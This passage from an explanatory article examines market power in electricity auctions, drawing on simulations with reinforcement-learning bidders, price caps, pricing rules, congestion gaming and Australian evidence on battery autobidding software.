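Most households do not pay the hourly auction price. Their retailer buys much of its electricity in advance and charges a tariff that may stay fixed for months. If retailers had bought 90% of the 150 MWh in advance at €30, an auction price of €49 would cost them €285 more per hour instead of €2,850. This protection lasts until the contracts expire. A generator that expects €49 in the auction has no reason to sign a new contract at €30, so a lasting markup eventually raises prices for all consumers.

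The bill rises by a smaller percentage than the auction price because the bill also covers networks, taxes and the retailer's costs. Pan and colleagues use a retail tariff of €333.40 per MWh in their simulation of a Belgian neighbourhood. Adding the full €19 markup to that tariff would raise it by about 6%, compared with a 63% rise in the auction price.

System operators also pay for reserves, for relieving congested transmission lines and for topping up some generators' revenues. They usually recover these costs through separate charges, so comparing auction prices alone can miss part of what consumers pay.

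### Waste in simulated markets

Battery owners can raise the total fuel cost of generation by charging and discharging too little. Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, simulated 48 identical batteries with a total capacity of 2.4 GW, in a market where generators bid their fuel costs. They varied the number of battery owners from one to 48 and optimised each owner's policy for revenue. As ownership became more concentrated, the batteries earned more and total fuel costs rose. A single owner moved less electricity from cheap hours to expensive ones, which kept the price gap wide. With many small owners, revenue and fuel costs were close to those under a planner who minimised fuel costs.

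The extra fuel cost is waste, because the batteries and the generators' bids were the same in every case. However, the researchers used the market model directly to calculate improvements to each policy, so the experiment does not show that owners would find these policies by trial and error. They also point out that operators struggle to spot this kind of withholding. An operator can compare a gas plant's offer with the price of gas, but the cost of using a battery now is the profit it could earn later.

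*Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026) studies a small community whose members trade with each other and with the outside grid. The community paid the grid $5.71 a day when its members ignored their own effect on prices and $6.07 (6.3% more) when they learned to exploit it by exporting less. Payments between members cancel out, so the extra $0.36 is a loss to the community as a whole. Retraining one member at a time saved that member less than a cent a day, which suggests that the bids were close to a Nash equilibrium.

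Some of the $0.36 may not be waste. The strategic members finished with more energy in their batteries, so part of the money may have bought electricity they could use later. Part may also have been a transfer to the outside supplier, if the grid's price was above the cost of production.

Waste can be much larger in local flexibility markets, where the operator of a local network pays for changes in output or consumption that ease congestion on its lines. Only sellers in the right place can help, so each has more market power. In *Designing Efficient Local Flexibility Markets in the Presence of Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2024), learning agents exploited both pay-as-bid and locational pricing, which made dispatch severely inefficient. A payment rule designed to reward truthful bids was 15–23% more efficient than locational pricing.

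Higher profits alone do not show whether a trading strategy wasted resources. In *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), companies that managed small energy resources learned to trade across local energy, flexibility and balancing markets. They spent more in the energy market but saved more in the other two, and their profits rose by 40.6% on average. The increase could have come from moving electricity to where it was scarce, which is useful, or from creating a shortage in one market and being paid to relieve it in another.

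Learned bidding can also appear to save consumers money. Pan and colleagues simulated 1,200 Belgian households that had solar panels and batteries and traded with each other every 15 minutes. With the most profitable learner, the average household's net cost fell from €1.20 a day to between €0.69 and €0.77. But the batteries began each simulated day half full and stayed idle in the truthful benchmark, whereas the learners sold the stored energy and then kept the batteries nearly empty. Each battery had about 3.9 kWh to sell, worth roughly €0.90 at the average truthful price before losses. That is more than the saving, so the households might have saved nothing if they had had to refill their batteries.

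### How false costs mislead the operator

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev et al., 2026) describes the operator's task as minimising the cost of the day-ahead schedule plus the cost of corrections on the day. An operator that knows only the bids can minimise the cost based on those bids and still choose plants that raise the actual cost. When A bids €49, moving 10 MW from A to B appears to save €190 but actually costs €100 more. When A bids €115, replacing 70 MW of its output appears to save €4,750 but actually costs €1,900 more.

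False energy bids can also lead the operator to hold the wrong plant in reserve. A plant in reserve gives up energy sales, and Pan and colleagues' simulated operator estimates the lost margin as the energy price minus the plant's energy bid. Suppose the energy price is €60 per MWh and the operator must hold back one of two plants, with true costs of €20 and €40. It should choose the more expensive one, which gives up a margin of €20 instead of €40. But if the cheaper plant bids €50, its lost margin appears to be €10. The operator holds it back and runs the other plant, which costs €20 more per MWh.

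Congestion prices also become misleading. In the earlier example, where an 80 MW line connects A to the customers, truthful bids made prices at the two ends differ by €30, the true saving from one more megawatt of line capacity. If A bids €49, it still fills the line, but the price at its end rises to €49 and the difference shrinks to €1. If A bids €115, it sends only 30 MW, so the line is no longer full and the difference disappears. A planner relying on these prices would conclude that a bigger line was worth almost nothing.

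High prices can also attract investment that doesn't pay. At €115, the three-generator market looks short of capacity, although it has 220 MW to meet a demand of 150 MW. Suppose an investor builds a 30 MW plant with a marginal cost of €40, expecting to earn €75 per MWh towards the cost of building it. A is then no longer pivotal, and if the others bid truthfully, its best bid is €49, so the new plant earns only €9 per MWh.

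*A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* tests how a planner's assumptions about bids affect investment. On a 30-point grid, three generators with a marginal cost of $50 learned to bid, while the others bid their true cost of $55. In two cases, the planner first decided how much line capacity to add, assuming the three would bid $50 in one case and $90 in the other. The researchers then trained the generators on the resulting grid. In a third case, they optimised the lines and bids together.

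| Bids the planner assumed | Capacity added | Line cost, $ million a year | Payments to generators, $ million a year | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (truthful) | 0 | 0 | 138.39 | 138.39 |
| $90 | 81.4 MW | 8.14 | 119.71 | 127.85 |
| Learned during planning | 76.1 MW | 7.61 | 120.09 | 127.70 |

Expecting high bids saved about $10.5 million a year. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show which method is better, because each figure comes from a single training run that the researchers chose as representative.

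Most of the saving appears to be a transfer from generators to consumers. When the planner added capacity, one generator's profit fell from $26.2 million to $5.4 million, a larger drop than the total fall in payments. The planner who assumed truthful bids was right that the added capacity would not pay for itself through lower production costs. Its main benefit was to limit what that generator could charge, so the case for building it depends on whether the planner counts transfers from consumers to generators as a cost.

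### Top-up payments

When an operator runs a plant at a price below its offer, it makes up the shortfall with the separate payment mentioned earlier, which American markets call a make-whole payment or bid-cost recovery. According to Chen and colleagues, these payments can cover the costs of starting a plant and keeping it at minimum output as well as its energy bid. For energy alone, Norambuena-Guzman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Make-Whole Uplifts with a Minimum-Cost Uniform Price Adder*, give the formula

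top-up = max[(offer − price) × output, 0]

Suppose the price is €30 per MWh and the operator needs 50 MW for an hour from a plant with a marginal cost of €40 per MWh. If the plant offers €40, it earns €1,500 from the market and receives a €500 top-up, which together cover its cost. If it offers €45 and the schedule doesn't change, the top-up rises to €750 and the plant makes a profit of €250.

The plant can profit in this way even if it cannot influence the market price. As long as it receives a top-up, its total energy revenue equals its own offer times its output, as under pay-as-bid. Norambuena-Guzman and colleagues prove that each extra euro on the offer then raises the plant's net revenue by one euro per megawatt-hour it produces, plus or minus any change in its payment for keeping ramping capacity available. The proof assumes that the increase is too small to change the schedule. A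 larger increase might lead the operator to use another plant.

A learning agent could probably find this opportunity easily. Bidding even one euro above cost raises profit, so an agent that changes its bid in small steps would get a clear signal. Neither study trained learning agents, so this is a prediction.

The cost to consumers depends on what replaces the top-ups. In both studies' simulations, consumers paid more in total under the higher uniform prices the researchers propose instead. Norambuena-Guzman and colleagues compared the two payment rules using the same schedules, so their comparison excludes any saving from generators no longer inflating their offers.

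### Batteries that create the congestion they relieve

To relieve an overloaded line, an operator pays each company according to how far it departs from its baseline, the schedule it declared beforehand. A company can therefore earn more by declaring a schedule that worsens the overload, as in the inc-dec gaming described earlier. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier simulations in which learning agents discovered this strategy without knowing their rivals' costs or the details of the network.

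Pan and colleagues found a similar result in their local flexibility market, based on a Swiss network with 129 connection points. The operator buys flexibility from aggregators, companies that each control one battery in the simulation. One line in the network can overload, and only batteries beyond it can help. In the version with 24 aggregators, 12 batteries are beyond the line and can supply 2.51 MW, almost six times the operator's peak need when all batteries are idle. With so much competition, the market looks hard to exploit.

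Every hour, each aggregator chooses a price, a quantity and how much it plans to charge its battery. The operator adds the planned charging to the expected flow on the line and buys enough flexibility to bring the flow down to 98% of the line's limit. An aggregator can supply flexibility by cancelling planned charging or discharging its battery.

Suppose the line's limit is 10 MW and the operator buys relief only when the expected flow exceeds 9.8 MW. At an expected flow of 9.7 MW, it needs none. If an aggregator then plans to charge at 0.5 MW, the expected flow rises to 10.2 MW and the operator has to buy 0.4 MW of relief. The operator might pay the same aggregator to cancel most of the charging it had just planned.

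The lowest permitted price is 149.88 Swiss francs (CHF) per MWh, enough to cover the cost of replacing the energy a battery discharges, including losses and wear. Cancelling charging incurs none of these costs, so the whole payment is profit. An aggregator can therefore exploit the market while bidding the minimum, and a test based only on high bids would not detect this.

With truthful bids and no planned charging, the operator bought flexibility in 43 of the 864 test hours, or 5.0%. When learners using SAC with a shared network replaced the truthful aggregators, the share of hours rose to 18.7%. With 34 aggregators, it rose from 4.9% to 15.4%. All four types of learner increased purchases, and more than 80% of the daily volume was beyond what the operator would have bought under truthful bidding. Prices mostly stayed within 1% of the minimum.

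The comparison probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the truthful aggregators never plan to charge, while real ones would have to recharge their batteries. Untrained networks may also plan some charging by chance. But a second experiment shows that the charging made the learners' strategy profitable. Pan and colleagues added a monitor that left the learners' charging out of the baseline. Purchases fell sharply in all six pairs of runs with 34 aggregators, from an average of about 3.2 MWh a day to 0.15 MWh. Each learner's daily return fell from about CHF 118 to CHF 1.

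At the minimum price, 3.2 MWh would cost the operator about CHF 480 a day. Much of this is a transfer from the customers who pay for the network to the aggregators. Some may be waste, because the operator can end up paying one battery to discharge while another charges, which loses energy and wears out both.

A real operator would find the monitor harder to apply, because the operator would have to work out which charging was strategic. Companies often have good reasons to charge their batteries when electricity is cheap, even if a line is nearly full. Van der Holst and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes less effective when companies declare schedules that look reasonable for their equipment.

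They study an alternative that doesn't require judging anyone's motives. Before the day-ahead auction closes, the operator can reduce a company's connection capacity for certain hours so that the company cannot declare such high consumption. In their simulations of an electric-car fleet, this cut the operator's cost of relieving congestion substantially, by 25% in one example, with little effect on the fleet's profits. The fleet calculated its optimal strategy instead of learning one, and the fleet and the operator knew each other's objectives and constraints. The researchers therefore regard their results as upper bounds on what either side could achieve.

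## Simulated tests of price caps and other market rules

In a simulation, researchers can change one market rule and keep everything else the same. They train the agents under the old rule and again under the new one, then compare prices, payments and production costs. Pan and colleagues tested their monitor for self-made congestion this way. A market rule changes what a generator may bid or what it is paid, unlike a penalty that a programmer writes into an agent's reward.

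Retraining matters because agents adapt to the rule. Suppose A has learned to bid €115 at a demand of 150 MW, and the operator switches from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid. If nobody changed their bids, customers' payments would fall from €17,250 an hour to €8,250, because B and C would receive only the €30 and €50 they bid. But B and C would soon learn to bid €114, raising payments to €17,130. A would then undercut them, and the bids would keep changing. Without retraining, the simulation would show the initial saving but not the later changes in bids that erode it.

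A new market rule could also look effective only because the retraining failed. In *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding*, a generator with a marginal cost of $50 usually learned to bid about $90. In one run, however, its bidding got worse after about 5,000 training episodes and its bids fell. Electricity then looked cheap even with little line capacity, so the planning program cut back the line it had been expanding.

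To fix this, the researchers kept a record of 2,000 past episodes, compared those with similar line capacities, and used only the most expensive in each group. This worked for the planner, but it means treating low prices as learning failures, which would be a mistake when testing whether a rule lowers prices. As a safer check, Xu and colleagues recommend first trying the learning algorithm in a market where the best bid is known.

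### Price caps

Lowering the cap from €115 to €100 cuts A's profit from bidding at the cap from €2,850 to €2,400, which is less than the €2,610 it earns by bidding €49. A therefore switches to €49, so a 13% cut in the cap lowers the price by 57%. Any cap below €107 would make A switch if B and C bid their costs. If the researcher had lowered A's old bid to the new cap without retraining A, the price would have been €100.

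A learner that moves in small steps from its old bid would also end up at €100, so the researcher would have to restart training from several bids to find the lower price.

Even then, a price of €100 can be an equilibrium. If C bids €47 or less, A earns more by bidding at the cap than by undercutting C, and C loses nothing by bidding low as long as A sets the price. A simulation that forbids bids below cost cannot produce this outcome, so it may make a cap look more reliable than it is.

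*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* tested price caps in its model of the 2018 British market. The researchers trained bidders under a cap of £600/MWh, to represent having no cap, and under one of £150/MWh, about twice the 2018 average price. Under the lower cap, the average price stayed at roughly £60–80 whatever the strategic bidder's size, whereas the largest groups reached £170–220 under the higher cap. When the researchers tried a range of caps on the largest group, the price rose significantly once the cap passed about £190.

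The lower cap may have reduced the average price without changing anyone's strategy. Under both caps, the largest group mostly bid either the maximum or zero. Suppose the price is at the cap in a quarter of all hours and £60 in the rest. The average is then £195 with a cap of £600 and £82.50 with a cap of £150, close to the simulated results. Rerunning the bidders trained under the £600 cap, with any bid above £150 reduced to £150, would show how much retraining contributed to the fall in price.

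The jump at £190 probably has a different cause from A's similar switch at €107. A switches because it weighs a higher price against lost sales. The simulated group had no reason to do this because it was rewarded with the market price alone. The paper suggests that the group's bids begin to exceed those of its truthful rivals at around £190.

A cap that is too low causes shortages. If demand were 170 MW and the cap €45, C could not cover its marginal cost of €50 and would stay off. A and B can supply only 160 MW between them, so 10 MW of demand would go unmet.

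A price cap's effect on investment is slower and harder to see. Suppose a backup plant has a marginal cost of €100/MWh and costs €40,000 a year per megawatt to build and maintain. If it runs only in the 20 hours a year when demand exceeds all other capacity, it needs a price of €2,100/MWh in those hours to break even. With a cap of €500/MWh, it would earn €8,000 per megawatt towards its €40,000 annual cost, and nobody would build it unless the operator paid for its capacity separately.

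The British simulation could not show this effect because it covered a single year and left out the part of the model in which companies invest. The researchers chose a £150 cap partly to leave room for higher prices when supply was short, but did not test whether it left enough room.

### Replacing high bids

A cap applies to every bid in every hour. American system operators also replace individual bids that they consider too high, a practice called offer mitigation. Broadly, New England's operator replaces a bid with a reference level based on the seller's costs if the seller is pivotal, the bid is well above the reference level, and the bid raises the market price substantially.

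Suppose the operator in the three-generator market replaces a pivotal generator's bid only if it exceeds cost by more than €25 and raises the price by more than €25. A's bid of €115 meets all these conditions, so the operator replaces it with €20 and A earns only €1,000. A bid of €49 would be accepted because it raises the price by only €19. A would therefore learn to bid €49, and the price would settle 63% above its level under truthful bidding. If B bid €49 instead, the operator would not examine the bid, because B is not pivotal.

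*Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (Yu, Liu and Price, 2010) tested a stricter procedure, modelled on PJM's, that California was planning to adopt. Price worked for the California system operator. Under this procedure, the operator first clears the market while ignoring the limits on power lines where congestion could leave a few sellers with little competition. It then clears the market again with every line limit in force. If a plant has to produce more in the second run, local congestion has increased the need for it, and it may have market power. If such a plant bid more than 110% of its marginal cost, the operator lowers the bid to that level. The operator then clears the market a final time.

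The simulation used a 225-point model of the western American grid and hourly data for May to October 2004. Twenty-three generators used Q-learning to set their reserve prices and a markup of up to 16% on their energy costs. The researchers ran each case 15 times and compared the average results with those from truthful bidding.

| Compared with truthful bids | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
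|---|---|---|
| Total payments | +9.7% | +2% |
| Production costs | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Largest generator's profit | +47.9% | No gain |

Two generators together owned 64% of the capacity in their area. On one day of high demand, they favoured markups of 12% and 8% without mitigation, and 8% and 4% with it, according to their Q-tables. Neither favoured the maximum of 16%, because smaller rivals would have taken some of their sales.

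The rule seems to have done more than reduce the highest bids. An agent choosing at random among markups of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16% would average 8%, and cutting the top two to 10% would lower that average only to 6.4%. The increase in payments fell much further, from 9.7% to 2%. The generators probably also bid less, because a generator that keeps its markup high is more likely to lose sales when the operator cuts another large generator's bid.

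The result without mitigation is weaker evidence of learning, because random markups averaging 8% might have raised payments by nearly as much. The agents also had little time to learn, since the simulation lasted 184 days and each Q-table had at least 132 combinations (12 situations by 11 actions). Because markups were limited to 16%, the test does not show how well the rule would restrain generators that could bid several times their cost.

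Yu and colleagues describe the two large generators' high markups as implicit collusion. They did not test whether either generator would punish the other for bidding a lower price, so the markups could equally result from unilateral market power.

### Uniform pricing or pay-as-bid

Day-ahead auctions usually use uniform pricing, while markets for reserves and balancing often use pay-as-bid, according to *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025). The European Commission argues that pay-as-bid would not make electricity cheaper, because sellers would bid the price at which they expected the market to clear. Simulations with learning agents have produced conflicting evidence on whether this is right.

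*Effect of market design on strategic bidding behavior* (Poplavskaya, Lago and de Vries, 2020) studied balancing energy, which operators buy to correct last-minute differences between supply and demand. In the traditional design, sellers set their energy prices when they commit capacity in advance. A European reform introduced a separate energy auction close to delivery. The study used Austrian data to simulate both designs under both pricing rules. Each seller owned four plants with marginal costs of €10–75/MWh. The sellers trained for one simulated year and were tested on a second. The table gives the average price, in €/MWh, when the operator needed extra energy.

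| Three sellers | Joint auction, pay-as-bid | Joint auction, uniform | Separate auction, pay-as-bid | Separate auction, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Learning | 294 | 269 | 269 | 178 |

Uniform pricing led to lower prices than pay-as-bid in both the joint and the separate auction, and the separate auction also lowered prices. The lowest price was still more than four times the truthful level. Doubling the number of learners to six reduced pay-as-bid prices only to €268 in the joint auction and €225 in the separate one. With one learner and five truthful sellers, prices were €92 to €108, mainly because the operator occasionally needed every seller.

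These prices are averages of the highest accepted bids, so they do not show which rule cost the operator less. The truthful price is €39 under both rules, even though cheaper plants receive less than that under pay-as-bid. For example, an operator might buy 10 MWh from each of two plants. If they bid €40 and €269 under pay-as-bid, the operator pays €3,090. If the higher bid is €178 under uniform pricing, both plants receive that price and the operator pays €3,560. Such bids are plausible because the learners tended to offer their cheap plants near cost and their expensive ones at high prices.

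The size of the markups also depends on the researchers' bid limit of ten times cost. They first tried a common limit of €500, but it gave sellers too many options, and they learned poorly with their cheap plants. Even with the final limit, a seller had over 200,000 combinations of bids for its four plants and only 8,760 hours in a training year. Training for up to five years did not improve the results much. In simpler tests with two sellers, the agents behaved as theory predicts. They bid at cost when their costs were equal and either could meet demand alone, and far above cost when the operator needed both.

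*Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market*, a 2021 follow-up by Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues, tested another part of the reform, which lets sellers without a capacity commitment offer balancing energy. The extra competition lowered energy costs even when there were few sellers. But the learners bid more strategically in the capacity auction to make up for lower energy profits, so testing the energy market alone would have exaggerated the benefit.

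Viehmann, Lorenczik and Malischek (2018), in *Multi-unit multiple bid auctions in balancing markets*, reached the opposite conclusion about pricing. They used Q-learning to simulate an auction for balancing capacity with four or eight sellers. Each seller divided its capacity into two equal blocks and could bid up to 10 for each. The operator paid more per unit under uniform pricing in every setting they studied, though the difference was smaller when prices were close to zero or to the cap.

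Under uniform pricing, sellers risk little by bidding high on part of their capacity. With four equal sellers, no production costs and demand at half of total capacity, the average bid was 2.0 for the first block and 7.9 for the second. Sellers sold 98% of their first blocks and 2% of their second, so they lost little revenue by bidding high on the second. If the operator accepted that bid, the price of the first block rose too. Under pay-as-bid, a low bid on the first block earns little whatever happens to the second, so sellers kept their two bids closer together.

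When one seller owned half the capacity, it usually set the price and its smaller rivals benefited, as B and C do when A bids €115. Under uniform pricing, the small sellers earned more per unit of capacity than the large one. Pay-as-bid pricing narrowed this advantage and sometimes reversed it.

Lower payments did not always come with lower production costs. In one set of simulations of four sellers with different costs, production was 4–10 percentage points cheaper under uniform pricing than under pay-as-bid at medium and high demand. When the same costs were distributed differently among the sellers, production under uniform pricing was almost 5 points more expensive at one level of demand. Viehmann and colleagues recommend pay-as-bid for markets with few sellers if low prices are the main aim, and prefer uniform pricing for markets with many.

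In *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets*, Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis (2025) also compared actual payments and found pay-as-bid cheaper. They proved that the most expensive equilibrium under pay-as-bid never costs more than the most expensive one under uniform pricing. But neither rule is always cheaper, because the cheapest equilibrium under one can cost less than some equilibrium under the other.

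They then simulated sellers using Hedge, the no-regret algorithm described earlier. In one market, four sellers had no costs, each could supply 30% of demand, and the highest possible bid was 800. Any three could together supply only 90% of demand, so the fourth was sure to sell at least 10% even if it bid 800. Under uniform pricing, the price quickly settled at 800.

Under pay-as-bid, the price moved in cycles. The sellers undercut each other until the price approached 267, then one went back to 800 and the others followed. At about 267, selling 30% of demand earns no more than selling 10% at 800. The average price was much lower than under uniform pricing, but a study that recorded only the last round could have reported almost any price between 267 and 800.

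In another of their markets, uniform pricing had an equilibrium that was cheaper than any under pay-as-bid, but the learners had trouble reaching it, and pay-as-bid was again cheaper on average. Comparing only the best equilibrium under each rule would have wrongly favored uniform pricing for these learners.

### Contracts and sellers that also buy

A company that buys more electricity than it produces has little reason to raise the price. Suppose A must buy 120 MWh an hour for customers on a fixed tariff. With truthful bids, it pays €3,600 for their electricity, receives €3,000 for its own output and spends €2,000 on production, for a net cost of €2,600. If it bid €115, its net cost would rise to €10,950.

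Yu and colleagues gave five of the plants in their simulation to retailers, each of which had to supply up to twice its plant's capacity. One plant's agent learned to bid close to cost on days of high demand when a retailer owned the plant, but learned a much higher markup when a generating company owned it. The companies that still only sold electricity earned about 1.1% less without mitigation and 1.5% less with it.

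Forward contracts should weaken the incentive to raise prices in a similar way. Yu and colleagues left them for later work, but they cite an equilibrium study of Texas that used no learning agents. In that study, large contract volumes weakened this incentive for the biggest companies.

### New power lines

Extra transmission can reduce market power with little change in the generator's bid. In *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets*, the 81 MW expansion described earlier cut the main generator's annual profit by about four-fifths. Its average bid only fell from $93.70 to $93.00, against a marginal cost of $50, so looking at bids alone would have missed the expansion's effect.

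When the planning program could add 50 MW to any of six lines, it expanded two of them, and the generator's average bid fell to $75.60. The researchers attribute the lower bid to less congestion on the second line. The total annual cost was $128.0 million, about the same as the $127.7 million from their best plan for expanding a single line, because the cost of the extra construction offset the savings on electricity. The other two learning generators bid $94.20 and $84.60 on average but earned almost nothing, so their high bids did not indicate market power.

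### Published market data

Information about demand can help a large seller judge when to bid high. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 110 or 150 MW. If A knows which level to expect, it bids €49 at the lower one and €115 at the higher one, and the average price is €82. If A does not know, it earns an average of €1,425 by bidding €115 and €2,030 by bidding €49, so it always bids €49 and the price is €49 at both demand levels.

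Regulators in Germany and Australia have changed what bidders can see. In 2011, the German regulator stopped the publication of rejected bids for one type of reserve because it feared that pivotal sellers were using them to raise prices. Viehmann and colleagues tested the idea by letting demand change gradually from one auction to the next and comparing a version in which sellers learned only the previous auction's prices with one in which they also learned its demand.

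In one simulated market, a large seller owned half the capacity and three small sellers shared the rest. Publishing past demand raised average prices under both pricing rules when demand was near the level at which the large seller became pivotal. The large seller bid higher when it knew capacity was scarce and lower when it knew capacity was plentiful. At high demand, where the large seller was nearly always pivotal, publishing past demand lowered prices slightly.

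When the sellers were equal, publishing the data hardly changed the average price, because higher prices during high demand were mostly offset by lower prices during low demand. The case for withholding data therefore depends on whether one seller is large enough to be pivotal some of the time.

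## Evidence from automated bidding in real markets

Software submits many of the bids in real electricity auctions, but public documents rarely explain how it chooses them. A program can follow fixed rules, calculate the best bid from a price forecast, or use reinforcement learning, as the simulated generators did.

### Who uses automated bidding

The best-documented case is the National Electricity Market in eastern and southern Australia. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) enforces the market's rules. According to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), automated systems now make the vast majority of rebids, or changes to submitted bids, for batteries and renewable plants. The AER defines these systems as algorithms that follow pre-defined instructions or rules with little or no human intervention. The definition does not require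 learning, so an instruction to sell whenever the price passes $300 would qualify, as would an elaborate calculation.

Battery operators rely on automated bidding software because they trade in several markets at once and their best bid can change every five minutes. Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms*, an article in an industry newsletter, argues that the operator of a large battery without an autobidder would lose out to competitors or need a big team of traders.

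The clearest account of an autobidder is in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a July 2024 staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules. It describes Mosaic, a program sold by Fluence that uses machine learning to forecast prices from thousands of variables, then calculates the best bids for the next period up to the next day. The paper cites Fluence's own website for the forecasting method, so that part is the vendor's description rather than an independent test.

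A bidding program that learns to forecast prices and treats its forecast as fixed will sell when the forecast is high, but its calculations will show no gain from withholding energy to raise the price. To exploit market power, it would also have to estimate how its own bids change the price.

Eschenbaum similarly describes autobidders as combining market data with the owner's settings, such as charge limits, contracts and risk tolerance, then forecasting prices and optimising the bids. None of these descriptions shows that a commercial autobidder uses reinforcement learning, though they don't rule it out. Abada and Lambin used Tesla's Autobidder as their motivating example and simulated battery operators that learned by trial and error, but they did not test Tesla's software.

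The evidence from Britain is less specific. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a request for information by the energy regulator, lists trading, pricing and market operations among the growing uses of artificial intelligence, but does not identify the methods traders use.

### Many owners, few software providers

The Australian market holds a separate uniform-price auction in each region every five minutes. A battery's owner divides its capacity among up to ten price bands. The owner must set the band prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but can move capacity between bands until shortly before each auction. The owner can therefore withhold energy by moving capacity from a low-priced band to a high-priced one.

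Eschenbaum studied 52 large batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and used company statements and other public sources to identify the bidding software provider for 42 of them, which have a total capacity of 6.64 GW. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of these batteries (2.32 GW) and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10 (2.19 GW), so the two programs controlled about two-thirds of that capacity. The data do not show whether any owner changed provider during the study.

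| Region | Batteries with a known provider | Providers | Largest provider's share of capacity | Herfindahl–Hirschman index of providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% | 4,620 |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% | 4,180 |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% | 4,140 |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL's in-house system, 29% | 2,010 |

In Queensland and Victoria, the concentration index for batteries is more than twice as high when measured by software provider as when measured by owner.

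This matters only if the provider influences the bids. Eschenbaum argues that owners rarely override the software because the calculations are complex and the auctions frequent, but has no data on how often they do. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) instead describes "human input and intention, with algorithmic execution". Both accounts could be true if owners choose the general settings and the software determines almost every individual bid.

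### The July 2025 disclosure reform

A battery's bids depend heavily on how much energy it has left. A nearly empty battery usually saves its remaining energy for the highest prices. Until July 2025, competitors had to infer each other's charge levels from market data. The market operator, AEMO, then began publishing the total charge of each region's batteries in the latest five-minute interval and each battery's level on the previous trading day.

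To see how bidding changed, Eschenbaum calculated the correlation between the bid levels of pairs of batteries during each day. A battery's bid level is the average price band in which it offers its capacity. A correlation of 1 means the two bid levels rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0 means they had no linear relationship.

| Pair of batteries | Bid level, before | Bid level, after | Rebid timing, before | Rebid timing, after |
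|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers and regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The timing of rebids became noticeably more similar for batteries with the same provider, especially within a region. The evidence is weaker for bid levels, whose correlation barely changed for same-provider pairs in the same region. The gap between these pairs and same-provider pairs in different regions grew by 0.045, but only because the correlation fell for pairs in different regions.

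Seasonal differences may also have contributed. The data from before the reform cover only April to June, while the data from after it cover July to February. Eschenbaum's comparison removes daily changes that affect all pairs equally, but not seasonal changes that affect some types of pair more than others.

Similar bids do not prove collusion. If two owners use the same forecast and it predicts a shortage at 7 p.m., both will save energy for 7 p.m. even if each cares only about its own profit. Similar bids can still hurt consumers. Forecast errors partly cancel out when many providers make separate forecasts, but a dominant provider's forecast moves a large share of the bids at once. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, this leaves the average price unchanged but raises prices during scarcity, when customers are also using more electricity.

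The reform may also have made the batteries' bids more efficient. In a random sample of possible changes to energy bids, at least one change would have earned the owner more than $1 in 21.7% of cases before the reform and 8.8% afterwards. (Dollar amounts in the Australian evidence are in Australian dollars.) The same information may therefore have both helped owners bid well and made their bids more alike.

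### How the conduct test works

Eschenbaum then tested whether batteries operate as if their objective included a weight on the profits of rivals with the same software, as a simulated agent's reward can.

The first step is to put a value on stored energy, because an idle battery may be saving it for a higher price later instead of withholding it. Eschenbaum calculated the value V of having S megawatt-hours in store under market conditions x:

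Vₜ(S, x) = max over S′ { π(S, S′, x) + δ E[Vₜ₊₁(S′, x′)] }

Here S′ is the energy left after the current interval, π is the profit in that interval, δ is the discount factor and E is the expected value given present conditions. The calculation works backwards from 10 p.m., when any remaining energy has a small value based on overnight prices. Eschenbaum updated the calculation every week using the previous 90 days of data. For the period before the reform, Eschenbaum had to reconstruct charge levels from each battery's charging and discharging. Levels reconstructed this way had a typical correlation of 0.956 with the published levels.

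In the second step, Eschenbaum changed one battery's bid by moving 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant capacity from just above the market price into the price band where the market cleared. The battery would then usually sell more and push the price down. The test covered auctions between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. in which at least two owners with the same provider had bids near the market price. Only 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries qualified, but they yielded 46,677 possible changes to energy bids.

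The third step is to clear the market again with the changed bid, holding every other bid fixed. Eschenbaum used nempy, an open-source copy of the operator's clearing software. Its prices typically differed from the real ones by $0.05/MWh, and more than 97% were within $20/MWh. Each rerun produced a new price and a new profit for every battery, with profit including the change in the value of its stored energy.

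The last step is to compare two amounts. Let G be the change in profit for the owner of the battery, and H the change for batteries that have the same provider but different owners. If the software gives those other owners' profits a weight of λ, the original bid makes sense when, on average,

G + λH ≤ 0

With λ = 0, the software counts only the profit of the battery's owner, while with λ = 1 it gives other customers' profits equal weight.

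Suppose offering more energy would earn a battery's owner $100 but cost the provider's other customers $150 by lowering the price. An independent owner should offer the extra energy. A program that gave the other customers' profits a weight of two-thirds or more would gain nothing by offering it, because 100 − ⅔ × 150 = 0. If the battery holds back, its behaviour fits such a program better than it fits an independent owner.

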